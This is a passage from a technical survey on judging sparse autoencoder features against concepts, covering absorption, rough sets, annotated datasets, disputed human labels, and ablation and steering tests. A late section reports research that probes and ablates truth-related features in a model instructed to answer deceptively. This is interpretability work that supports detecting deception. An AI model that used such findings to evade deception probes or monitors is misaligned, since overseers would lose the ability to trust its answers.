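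A boundary may come from the model's activations as well as from the SAE. The missed tokens were mostly non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that start with "ber". Among the nodes that were too wide, the probe typically identified the first letter of only 36% of missed tokens, though its accuracy over the whole test set was 95.8%. The model seems to encode the first letter of these words weakly, and a better SAE could not recover information that the activations barely contain. A probe trained on the full activations is therefore useful alongside any rough-set score. If the probe also fails on the boundary tokens, the features are not the only cause.

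### Absorption as overlap between features

Of the 682 tokens that the "s" feature missed, 486 met the test for absorption, and one other feature accounted for 306 of those. This other feature fired on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of them started with "s". The rest had "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController". It responded to the letters "st" in any position, so it was neither narrower nor wider than a feature for "s near the start".

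Adding the second feature to the table helps less than in the toy model. If a fifth of its tokens belong to the test set, about 390 of its test firings are on tokens that don't start with "s". Among tokens where it fires and the main feature is silent, the share that start with "s" is then at least 306/(306 + 390), or 44%, compared with 2.2% for the silent block before the split. In the rest of the silent block, the share falls to about 1.2%. The second feature therefore puts many of the missed tokens in one block, but that block is probably still mixed because of tokens like "RestController". Separating the tokens that start with "s" from the others would take more features.

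Zhang and colleagues argue from cases like this that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's concepts, rather than a specific concept inside a general one. They found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 SAEs, and none shared 70% or more of its tokens with the main letter feature. This comparison is partly circular, because a feature is classed as absorbing for firing where the main feature does not. Even a feature for "short" would fall short of 70%, although every token it fires on starts with "s". Better evidence is that about half of the absorbing features' tokens did not start with the letter. Many of these features fired on a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". Absorption by a strictly narrower feature, as in the toy model, may therefore be less typical than it first appeared.

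Across the SAEs, the rate at which main features missed tokens correlated only weakly with absorption (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only misses on which another feature associated with the letter fired. A table with one feature therefore can't show absorption, because all its misses look alike. Detecting absorption requires comparing recall before and after adding other features, as in the calculation above. Even with that comparison, only 19% of the tokens that the letters' nodes missed were absorbed, so most misses remain unexplained.

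The kind of error also changed with the number of active features per token. The following figures are averages over the letters for Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features. A feature counts as "specific" if at least half of its tokens fall under the letter.

| Active features per token | Precision of the main feature | Its F1 | How often it fires when a specific feature fires | Letter tokens on which only a specific feature fires |
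|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% | 35% |
| 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 91% | 4% |
| 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 99% | 0% |

With 40 active features, the main problem is misses, and a firing is fairly good evidence for the letter. With 640, absorption disappears, but the main feature also fires on many other letters, and its not firing is more informative than its firing. Tuning the SAE for fewer misses can therefore make a firing weaker evidence for the letter, and F1 alone doesn't show whether the problem is misses or false firings.

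A Top-K feature is silent when the number the SAE computes for it before the cut-off is either not positive or positive but not among the *K* largest. On tokens where a specific feature fired and the main letter feature did not, the main feature's number was positive 85% to 96% of the time in SAEs with *K* = 20, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. Recording positive numbers below the cut-off as a separate level might therefore separate many missed tokens from the rest of the silent block. How much this would help depends on how often the number is also positive on tokens without the letter.

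Absorption can also be partial. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft form, in which a general feature still fires, but more weakly as a specific one fires more strongly. For example, a tennis feature should become more active as the evidence for a tennis racket grows, but under soft absorption it becomes less active. The paper measures this with the correlation between the two activations, and found that both hard and soft absorption damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on images. In a table with activation levels, soft absorption would push clear examples of the general concept into the low level, where they would mix with doubtful cases.

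The word "absorption" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when an SAE would replace the features for apple, banana and pear with one for fruit. In their model, each fruit's vector is a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α, and *k* fruits are present at once. The SAE pays the squared error of its reconstruction plus λ for each active feature. Separate features rebuild the input exactly and cost λ*k*. The shared feature costs only λ, but leaves an error of α²*k*. It is at least as cheap when

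λ ≥ α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

For two fruits and α² = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 1. In simulations of 30 settings, the observed change was always within 15% of the predicted one, and trained Top-K SAEs came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. If only the shared feature remains, "fruit" is crisp and "apple" is rough, because apples and bananas fall in the same block. In the first-letter task, by contrast, the specific features remain and the general one has gaps.

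### Formal concept analysis and the upper approximation

Zhang and colleagues organise their results with formal concept analysis, which starts from the same kind of table as rough sets. Here the columns are on/off features. For a set of inputs *C*, let *f*(*C*) be the features that fire on every member of *C*. For a set of features *M*, let *g*(*M*) be the inputs on which all the features in *M* fire. The closure of *C* is *g*(*f*(*C*)), the smallest set containing *C* that can be selected by requiring some group of features to fire together. A formal concept is a set of inputs that equals its own closure, paired with the features that fire on all of it. The formal concepts form a lattice, an ordering from broad sets with few shared features to narrow sets with many.

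If the blocks come from the same features, the closure contains the rough upper approximation. For any input *x* in the upper approximation of *C*, its block contains some member *y* of *C*. Every feature in *f*(*C*) fires on *y*, and the same features fire on *x* as on *y*, so every feature in *f*(*C*) also fires on *x*. Therefore *x* is in the closure, *g*(*f*(*C*)).

The closure can be much larger, as a toy table from Zhang and colleagues' appendix shows.

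| Token | In the concept | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fires | fires | – | – |
| 2 to 4 | yes | fires | fires | fires | – |
| 5 | yes | fires | – | fires | fires |
| 6 | no | fires | fires | – | fires |
| 7 | no | fires | – | – | fires |
| 8 | no | fires | – | – | – |

They use the table for another purpose, but it can also be analyzed with rough sets. No token in the concept has the same firing pattern as a token outside it, so the lower and upper approximations both equal the concept and the accuracy is 1. Feature *a* is the only one that fires on all five tokens in the concept, but it also fires on the other three, so the closure is all eight tokens. Feature *a* is also the only one missing from the table's single reduct, {*b*, *c*, *d*}. The two methods differ because rough sets take into account which features don't fire as well as which do, and can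 combine several blocks of tokens with identical patterns. The closure uses only features that fire on every token in the concept.

The closure also does not supply a lower approximation, because it always contains the whole concept and does not identify which inputs are certain members. One could instead take the closure of the non-members and keep the inputs outside it, which lie inside the lower approximation by the argument above with members and non-members exchanged. But a feature can contribute to that region only if it fires on every non-member. The features of a sparse autoencoder fire on few inputs, so the region would almost always be empty, whatever the true lower approximation is.

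Zhang and colleagues don't cite Pawlak or mention rough sets. They grade the fit between features and concepts by three standards of their own.

- **Detection** requires some group of features to fire together on every member of the concept. The region where they fire together is a union of blocks, so it then contains the upper approximation. A feature that fires on everything meets this standard for every concept.
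- **Separation** also requires at least one of these features to be silent on each non-member. The concept is then crisp. The reverse doesn't hold, as the toy table shows: its concept is crisp, but no group of features fires together on exactly those five tokens.
- **Approximation** checks the fit on possible activations that don't occur in the data as well, and allows a stated amount of error. Rough sets have no equivalent, because they describe only the cases in the table.

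Zhang and colleagues prove a geometric condition for separating concepts with ReLU SAEs. Each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so the region where several features fire together is convex with flat sides. No number of features can therefore separate a ring-shaped concept from what lies inside it. A concept surrounded by others can be separated, but this takes several boundaries. In one test with artificial clusters of points, a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.405 with its best ReLU feature and 0.887 with seven features firing together. The theorem assumes that the features can be chosen freely, so a trained SAE may still lack the ones it needs.

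The exact closure was nearly useless on real features. Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of a wider and a narrower concept, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", and in 96% of them no selective feature fired on every token of the wider concept. They therefore accepted features that fire on at least 70% of a concept's tokens, which removes the guarantee that the result contains the upper approximation, or even the concept. Because each accepted feature misses different tokens, intersecting them all lost more than 30% of a letter's tokens for 84% of letters in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs. For this reason, they used the smallest accepted feature as a letter's node.

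Their analysis of the order between features adds information that separate scores can't. "Starts with st" lies inside "starts with s" by definition, but only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs kept the narrower concept's node inside the wider one's. In 39% the two concepts had essentially the same node, and in 29% neither node contained the other. In one SAE, for example, tokens starting with "tw" had the node of "w", because they also have a "w" near their start. When the researchers replaced prefixes with random subsets of a letter, the nodes failed to nest in this way only 1.4% of the time, against 27% for real prefixes, so the narrower concept's smaller size doesn't fully explain the effect. We therefore can't assume that a detector for a broad concept covers its subtypes, even when the labels guarantee that the concept includes them.

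### Synthetic data with known features

Letter labels are exact, but nobody knows which features the model uses for spelling. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from known features. They defined 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and made each activation by summing the few features that were present. Some features were more common than others, some tended to occur together, and many formed trees in which a specific feature could appear only with the general feature above it. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations.

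Each SAE feature was matched to the closest true feature and scored on how well the two agreed. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common true features averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968, so most of the error came from the SAEs rather than from missing information in the activations. As in the first-letter task, SAEs with more active features had higher recall and lower precision. Strict approximation accuracy would not have shown the gap between probes and SAEs, because a typical probe and a typical SAE feature would both score 0.

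The SAEs had only a quarter as many features as the data, which makes them more likely to combine several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to have a feature for everything. They acknowledge that real activations may not be sums of fixed directions, and may have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. Good results on simulated data are necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

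Known features also let researchers test the scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench by repeating each with different random seeds, following the scores during training, and, where possible, comparing them with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data. Two of the six failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off selected features harms the probe for one class more than the probes for others, gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether switching off features makes a biased probe less biased, gave scores that could correlate negatively with true quality when many features were switched off.

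The most reliable evaluation was a form of sparse probing on 113 datasets. With one feature per concept, a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs was enough to exceed the noise from random seeds, while an older version with five datasets required a difference of 0.035. Even the newer version was poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE. Of 34 measures, including several settings of each evaluation, only seven separated such variants clearly better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, so there is no comparable estimate of noise for the differences in absorption between SAEs.

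A rough-set score could be tested in the same experiments. Chanin's synthetic concepts, which include single true features and combinations such as "both of these are present", have exact labels and known reducts. His controls include a perfect SAE built from the true features, SAEs with random weights, and concepts that depend on true features outside the 4,096 most common. With one on/off feature at a time, strict accuracy would be 1 for the perfect SAE on the concepts it covers, but 0 for nearly every trained SAE. With all 4,096 features at once, the blocks would probably be so small that even random SAEs would score close to 1. A usable score would have to limit the number of features, tolerate some exceptions, and rank the trained SAEs above the random ones and below the perfect one.

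## Datasets labelled by people, and labels on which people disagree

A program can check whether a token starts with "s", but people have to decide whether a bird has a striped breast or a tweet is offensive. They make mistakes, and some apply a concept more broadly than others. The simpler case is a dataset that gives each item a single yes-or-no label for each concept.

### Matching features with annotated attributes

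In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used two collections of photographs, CUB and COCO. Annotators had marked the birds in CUB for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and the everyday scenes in COCO for 80 kinds of object. A feature fires on an image if its activation is above zero.

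One-to-one matching assigns each attribute the feature with the highest F1. Group matching assigns it several features, added in steps, and counts the attribute as detected if at least one of them fires.

1. Choose the feature that best fits the images with the attribute, using a version of F1 that gives precision more weight. Later features can make up for misses but can't undo false alarms.
2. Set aside the images on which this feature fires.
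3. Choose the feature that best fits the remaining images with the attribute, and keep it only if the whole group's F1 rises. Otherwise stop.

The last two steps repeat up to a limit of three features by default. Klotz and colleagues average the F1 over all attributes and subtract the average for an untrained SAE, because a larger SAE produces more matches by chance.

Groups of features consistently scored higher than single ones, but only when their features complemented each other. For one type of SAE on COCO, the scores above the untrained baseline were as follows.

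| Features in the SAE | Ten features with the best individual F1 | Up to ten features chosen in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

With a limit of 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed at most five, and very few needed more than ten. On the bird dataset, every type of SAE performed well below probes trained on the full activations.

Group matching counts a group as firing when any one of its features fires, which limits what it can find. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, for which an SAE might have one feature for stripes and one for the belly. Suppose the first fires on 300 birds, the second on 500, and both on exactly the 100 birds with striped bellies. The stripes feature has an F1 of 0.5 and the group of both features has an F1 of 0.25, so the procedure keeps only the stripes feature. In a rough-set table with a column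 for each feature, the birds on which both features fire form a pure block and no other block contains a bird with a striped belly, so the approximation accuracy is 1. A low group score can therefore mean that the attribute depends on a combination of features.

### Testing a match with edited images

One COCO feature matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly were all tennis scenes, and one contained no visible ball. To tell whether the feature responds to balls or to tennis, a researcher needs two images that differ only in the ball.

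Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image generator. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of birds in which one attribute replaced another, such as a spotted breast for a plain one, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object disappeared. A match passes on a pair if the group for the added attribute switches on and the group for the removed attribute switches off. The score is the average change for added attributes minus the average change for removed ones. A perfect score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, because the scenes have only removals.

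Each pair also supplies an entry of the discernibility matrix, with most other differences between the two images removed. If none of the group's features changes, the two images share a mixed block.

Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. On the birds, SAEs with better matches generally responded better to the edits, but larger Top-K SAEs had better matches and much worse responses. On the scenes, the correlation between match and response scores was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. A good match on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to the attribute itself.

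The researchers also counted how often an edit switched the group for an attribute it should have left unchanged. This happened in 21% of cases on the birds and 12% on the scenes, although they call the drift low. Flawed edits may account for some of it, since up to about 10% of the bird pairs may contain errors.

Three of the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features were too broad. The labels had faults too. One of the strongest images for "striped breast" was clearly striped but had the wrong label. When each image has only one label, wrong labels, hard cases and poor features all lower F1 in the same way. Several labels per item can help to tell these causes apart.

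### How five people vote on offensive tweets

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Native English speakers in the United States marked each tweet as offensive or not. The researchers chose many tweets that were likely to divide people, so they estimated how votes would be distributed in the full pool of about 400,000.

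| Votes for "offensive" | Labelled tweets | Estimate for the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 34.1% | 65.1% |
| 1 of 5 | 19.0% | 15.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 15.6% | 7.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 12.9% | 4.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 8.1% | 3.4% |

In the full pool, about 11% of tweets would have a majority for "offensive", but only three in ten of those would be unanimous. About 35% of all tweets in the pool would have at least one vote for "offensive".

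Careless rating explains little of this disagreement. In *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) examined 2,574 of the tweets on which the raters had disagreed. A linguist attributed 1,699 of the disagreements to subjectivity (such as different attitudes to swearing), 503 to ambiguity (such as sarcasm), 360 to missing information and 12 to carelessness, though strict quality control had already removed many careless raters. Assigning reasons was partly a matter of judgement, since about 40% of the tweets had more than one reason and a second linguist agreed only moderately with the first.

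Some disagreements disappear when raters see each other's answers. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments with several questions about each, raters gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked which differing answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. A researcher should therefore let raters review a disagreement before treating it as a property of the concept.

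### Three ways to use the votes

Suppose three of five raters call a tweet offensive. A majority vote labels it offensive, the same label it gives a tweet that all five raters call offensive. If the vote share is instead treated as a fuzzy degree, the tweet is offensive to degree 0.6. If it is treated as a probability, a rater drawn at random has a 60% chance of calling the tweet offensive.

*Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (Harju and Mesaros, 2023) extends F1 to degrees with the same minimum rule as the fuzzy IoU, and shows how much rounding to a majority can change the score. In one example, the predictions are close to the human degrees but on the other side of 0.5, so F1 is 0 after rounding and 0.84 with the degrees. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) compares six measures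 on six datasets and finds that a fuzzy F1 of this kind is among the best. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists measures for the probability treatment, such as cross-entropy, which compare the whole distribution of votes with the model's prediction.

For an on/off feature, the fuzzy and probability treatments give the same precision, which is the average vote share of the texts on which it fires. An imaginary feature that fires on exactly the tweets with a majority for "offensive" in the full pool has an F1 of 1 against majority labels. Against vote shares, its precision is 0.78, its recall 0.59 and its F1 0.67. The highest F1 any on/off feature could reach on these votes is 0.70, by firing on every tweet with two or more votes for "offensive". An F1 against vote shares means little unless it is compared with this maximum.

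The treatments differ once the feature's activation is graded. If the rescaled activation is 0.6 on every tweet with three votes, this is a perfect match under the fuzzy F1. As a probability, 0.6 is well calibrated for these raters but has a Brier score of 0.24, because it can't predict any one rater's vote.

The better way to treat a disputed label depends on why people disagree. If a tweet refers to an earlier message that the raters can't see, that message might settle the question, so a probability makes sense. If raters differ on how much swearing is acceptable, a degree is more natural. Neither suits a political slogan that half the raters find deeply offensive and half find harmless, because a degree of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that everyone finds it mildly offensive. In that case, it is better to treat each group's labels as a separate concept. *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and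 colleagues, makes it possible to compare groups' labels for chatbot safety. The researchers had 123 people each rate the same 350 conversations, kept the 104 raters whose work was reliable, and recorded each person's age, gender and ethnicity.

A vote share is also imprecise when there are few raters. If three out of five raters vote yes, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the rater population that would vote yes runs from 15% to 95%. With 62 votes out of 104, it narrows to roughly 50% to 69%. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that texts in one toxicity dataset had between 3 and 4,936 raters each. A text that one out of three raters calls toxic gets a toxicity of 0.33, and a text that 100 out of 1,000 call toxic gets 0.10, although the first may be no more toxic than the second.

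### Grading the feature and the concept together

Majority votes and vote shares both reduce a feature's performance to one score, which can be low because the feature is poor or because the concept is vague. The grading below is a new proposal for distinguishing these two causes, and its numbers are invented. It sorts texts into nine cells by the raters' labels (all accept, split or all reject) and the feature's classification (in, undecided or out).

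Tolerant approximations with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.05 classify each of the feature's activation levels as "in", "undecided" or "out". They are calculated only from texts on which all the labellers agreed. Each text on which labellers disagreed then gets the classification of its activation level. Including these split texts in the calculation would make the feature look worse from the start if the concept was vague.

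Here are two features, each tested for its own concept on 1,000 texts. A text counts as in the concept if the feature's level is high, undecided if it is low, and out if the feature is silent.

| | Raters | In | Undecided | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague concept | All accept | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| | Split | 20 | 160 | 20 |
| | All reject | 0 | 10 | 690 |
| Poor feature | All accept | 60 | 120 | 10 |
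| | Split | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| | All reject | 0 | 90 | 700 |

Suppose that about half of the split texts at each level have a majority in favour (two of the five at the high level and eight of the 15 at the low level). Each concept then has 200 texts by majority vote. Each feature fires on 290 texts, 190 of which have the concept, so both features have a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.78.

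The cells show why the scores fall short. In the first case, people disagree on 160 of the 180 undecided texts, and the feature correctly settles 780 of the 800 unanimous texts, so a better feature could raise the scores only a little. In the second case, people agree on 210 of the 225 undecided texts, and the feature settles only 60 of the 190 texts that everyone accepts, so most of the shortfall comes from the feature or the model's activations.

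The four corner cells are the easiest to interpret, because the raters agree and the feature either matches their label or doesn't. The feature is harder to judge when it gives a definite classification to a text on which the raters disagree. It may match one group's use of the word, which a researcher could check by comparing it with each rater's votes separately.

(Calculating F1 on the unanimous texts alone would also separate the two cases, at 0.95 and 0.78. It would not show whether the split texts fall in the undecided level or are spread over all three.)

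Results from Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that real detectors resemble a mixture of the two cases. Their classifier, a fine-tuned BERT language model, had an F1 of 0.86 on unanimous tweets, 0.77 on four-to-one splits and 0.57 on three-to-two splits. It did worst where people disagreed most, but it also made errors where they all agreed. BERT also did poorly when trained to tell ambiguous tweets from clear ones. If current models also fail to tell them apart, few features will leave undecided the same texts that people disagree about.

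The rows depend on the number of raters. With five raters, a text that 20% of people would reject is still accepted by all five about a third of the time, so the "all accept" row contains some contested texts. With 104 raters, a text that only 1% of people would reject has about a 65% chance of at least one dissenting vote, so the row leaves out some texts that nearly everyone would accept. For large panels, "at least 90% accept" is a more sensible rule than "all accept".

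### Category boundaries and typical members

People can also agree that something belongs to a category and still consider it a poor example. A penguin is certainly a bird, but most people find a robin more typical. Typicality is therefore different from fuzzy membership, and it is not an error for a bird feature to fire strongly on penguins.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models organise categories as people do. They used ratings from 1970s psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and the internal representations of more than 40 models. They clustered the items by their representations and compared the clusters with the human categories. The models' best layers averaged about 0.55 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match.

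They then measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category name and compared these similarities with the human typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and a version of BERT reached 0.38. The models recovered the broad boundaries of categories much better than the order of typicality within them. However, a model could represent typicality in other ways, without placing "robin" closer than "penguin" to the word "bird".

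*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated both tests with SAE features instead of full representations, mainly on the small model Gemma 3 270M. It measured the similarity of two words by the IoU of the sets of features that fire on them. The features recovered the category boundaries no better than the full representations did, and for most categories the correlation with typicality was around zero. The test ignored how strongly each feature fired, so it does not show whether a single "bird" feature has a higher activation on robins than on penguins.

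A second experiment has more direct consequences for rough sets. Bolik and colleagues took 200 nouns and put up to five adjectives before each, as in "yellow shovel". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features that had fired on the noun alone stopped firing on it, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share grew with each adjective. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had dropped to near zero on the noun, and few had become strongly negative. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it showed much the same losses.

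If a table uses all of an SAE's features, "shovel", "yellow shovel" and "old yellow shovel" will usually fall in different blocks, even though every rater would accept all three as shovels. A feature that separates shovels from other things when the texts are bare nouns may not fully separate them in ordinary sentences, so the labelled texts need to include the concept in varied phrases.

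## Intervention experiments on whether the model uses the feature

A feature may fire on exactly the right texts, however people phrase them, and still have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are lies, and two features each fire on exactly those 100. Even if only the first feature affects later layers of the model, both have the same table of firings and labels, so both have an F1 and an approximation accuracy of 1.

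More observational data may not show whether the model uses the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from observed activations and outputs do not, in general, determine the size or even the direction of the effect of changing a feature. Natural texts vary a model's activations only in some directions, so two models could respond identically to every activation in the data and still respond differently to a change in another direction. Correlations, probes and rough-set scores would all give the same results for both models. The proof assumes that a researcher has only the observed data. A researcher who can run the model can change the feature and measure the effect.

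### Removing and adding a feature

Ablation removes a feature. For an SAE feature, it takes five steps.

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer that the SAE reads.
2. Compute the SAE's features from that layer's activations.
3. Set the chosen feature to zero and leave the others alone.
4. Rebuild the layer's activations from the edited features and run the rest of the model on them.
5. Compare the output with that of a baseline run in which the SAE rebuilt the activations without any edit.

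*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this baseline because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, which can change the output by itself. Another way to avoid the problem is to subtract only the feature's own contribution from the original activations *h*:

*h*′ = *h* − *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the feature's activation and *d*ᵢ is the vector it adds to the layer. Steering instead adds *s* × *d*ᵢ, where the researcher chooses the strength *s* and then checks whether the concept appears in the model's output. If *s* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text often breaks down into repetition.

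According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on the tested texts, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a given context. But steering may bypass the computation that normally activates the feature. Ablation can understate a feature's role because, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out, the model can often recover the same information from another token.

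Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing one of them did not disrupt unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. This resembles a table with an empty core, where no single feature is indispensable but some group of features is.

### What fires a feature and what it promotes

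*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that even high-scoring explanations can be inaccurate. It sampled 300 of the best-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test sentences that matched its explanation, and 50% of the sentences it fired on matched the explanation. The average F1 was 0.56.

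Huang and colleagues then swapped activations between prompts. For example, they ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations changed the answers about as often as swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons whose activations correlated with the concept changed the answers much more often, and in the first layer the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The fit between activations and a concept therefore helped identify groups of neurons that affected the answers, but they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

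One reason for such failures is that the text that activates a feature can differ from the text the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

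Each description was tested against both the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs it produces. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a second model saw three sets of texts, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

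| Source of the description | Gemma-2 SAE features, input test | Output test | Llama-3.1 neurons, input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that fire the feature most strongly | 56.6% | 49.2% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Words that the feature's vector favours | 50.1% | 56.5% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Words that become likelier under steering | 44.7% | 54.9% | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% | 86.2% | 41.8% |

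For the neurons, descriptions based on the strongest examples did well on inputs but barely better than guessing on outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until every feature changed the model's predictions by a set amount, so the poor output results show that the descriptions missed the effect, not that the effect was small.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort features by two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that get the highest logits when the feature's vector is applied directly to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, the researchers steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the rise in probability, weighted by rank, of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens.

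In two Gemma-2 models, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the reverse. One early feature fired on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A later feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

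A feature can be a good detector and still get a low input score. A feature that fired on every "Merry" and promoted "Christmas" would detect "Merry" perfectly, but it would score 0 if "Merry" was not among its 20 tokens. The finding is that features seldom promote the words that make them fire, which is more of a problem for labels than for detection.

Choosing features by output score improves steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on the benchmark AxBench, but this compares their filtered features with earlier published results. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, or by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in the earlier results.

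### Detection without use, and use without detection

Later studies have found the same gap in larger models. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for a Portuguese feature. Many of the features they submitted separated Portuguese from other text well, but only a few steered the output reliably. One made the model answer in fluent Portuguese, while several others had no effect on any of six prompts.

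In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked 16,384 SAE features twice, by how closely each feature's vector aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

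They then ablated features from each group. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally small sets of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was narrower, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

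The probe-only ranking also didn't account for how strongly each feature fired. Ablating features selected by both activation and alignment changed 17.6% of the answers. Data on when a feature fires can therefore help find features that affect the model's answers, but can't confirm that they do.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little about the concept from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects, where replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the models' answers. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from activations that no longer affected the answer.

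### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns the three conditions for representation (information, use and possible misrepresentation) into tests, and rough sets bear on each differently.

| Criterion | Harding's test | What rough sets contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe can predict the property on new inputs | Which inputs the features settle and which they leave undecided |
| Use | Removing the information makes the output worse in an expected way | Nothing, unless someone intervenes |
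| Misrepresentation | Correcting the information on an input makes the output better in an expected way | A list of exceptions on which to try the correction |

The test of whether the model uses a property has two safeguards. The intervention should leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged, because removing one kind of information can damage another. The change in the model's output must also match the information removed. After "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about whether the subject is singular leads to 50% for each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention has affected tense instead.

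By this standard, the evidence from Tiwari and colleagues is mixed. In one test on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's confidence stayed high. They regard this consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But removing information about truth should lower the model's confidence, and ablating features that merely promoted the word "True" would produce much the same shift. The experiment shows that the features affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses them to judge truth.

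The exceptions in a rough-set table are a place to start looking for misrepresentation. Suppose a "deception" feature doesn't activate on a lie that the model fails to flag. A researcher could raise the feature's activation on that text and see whether the model now flags the lie. If it does, and little else changes, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the lie. If the model still doesn't flag it, the feature may only be an imperfect detector of deception.

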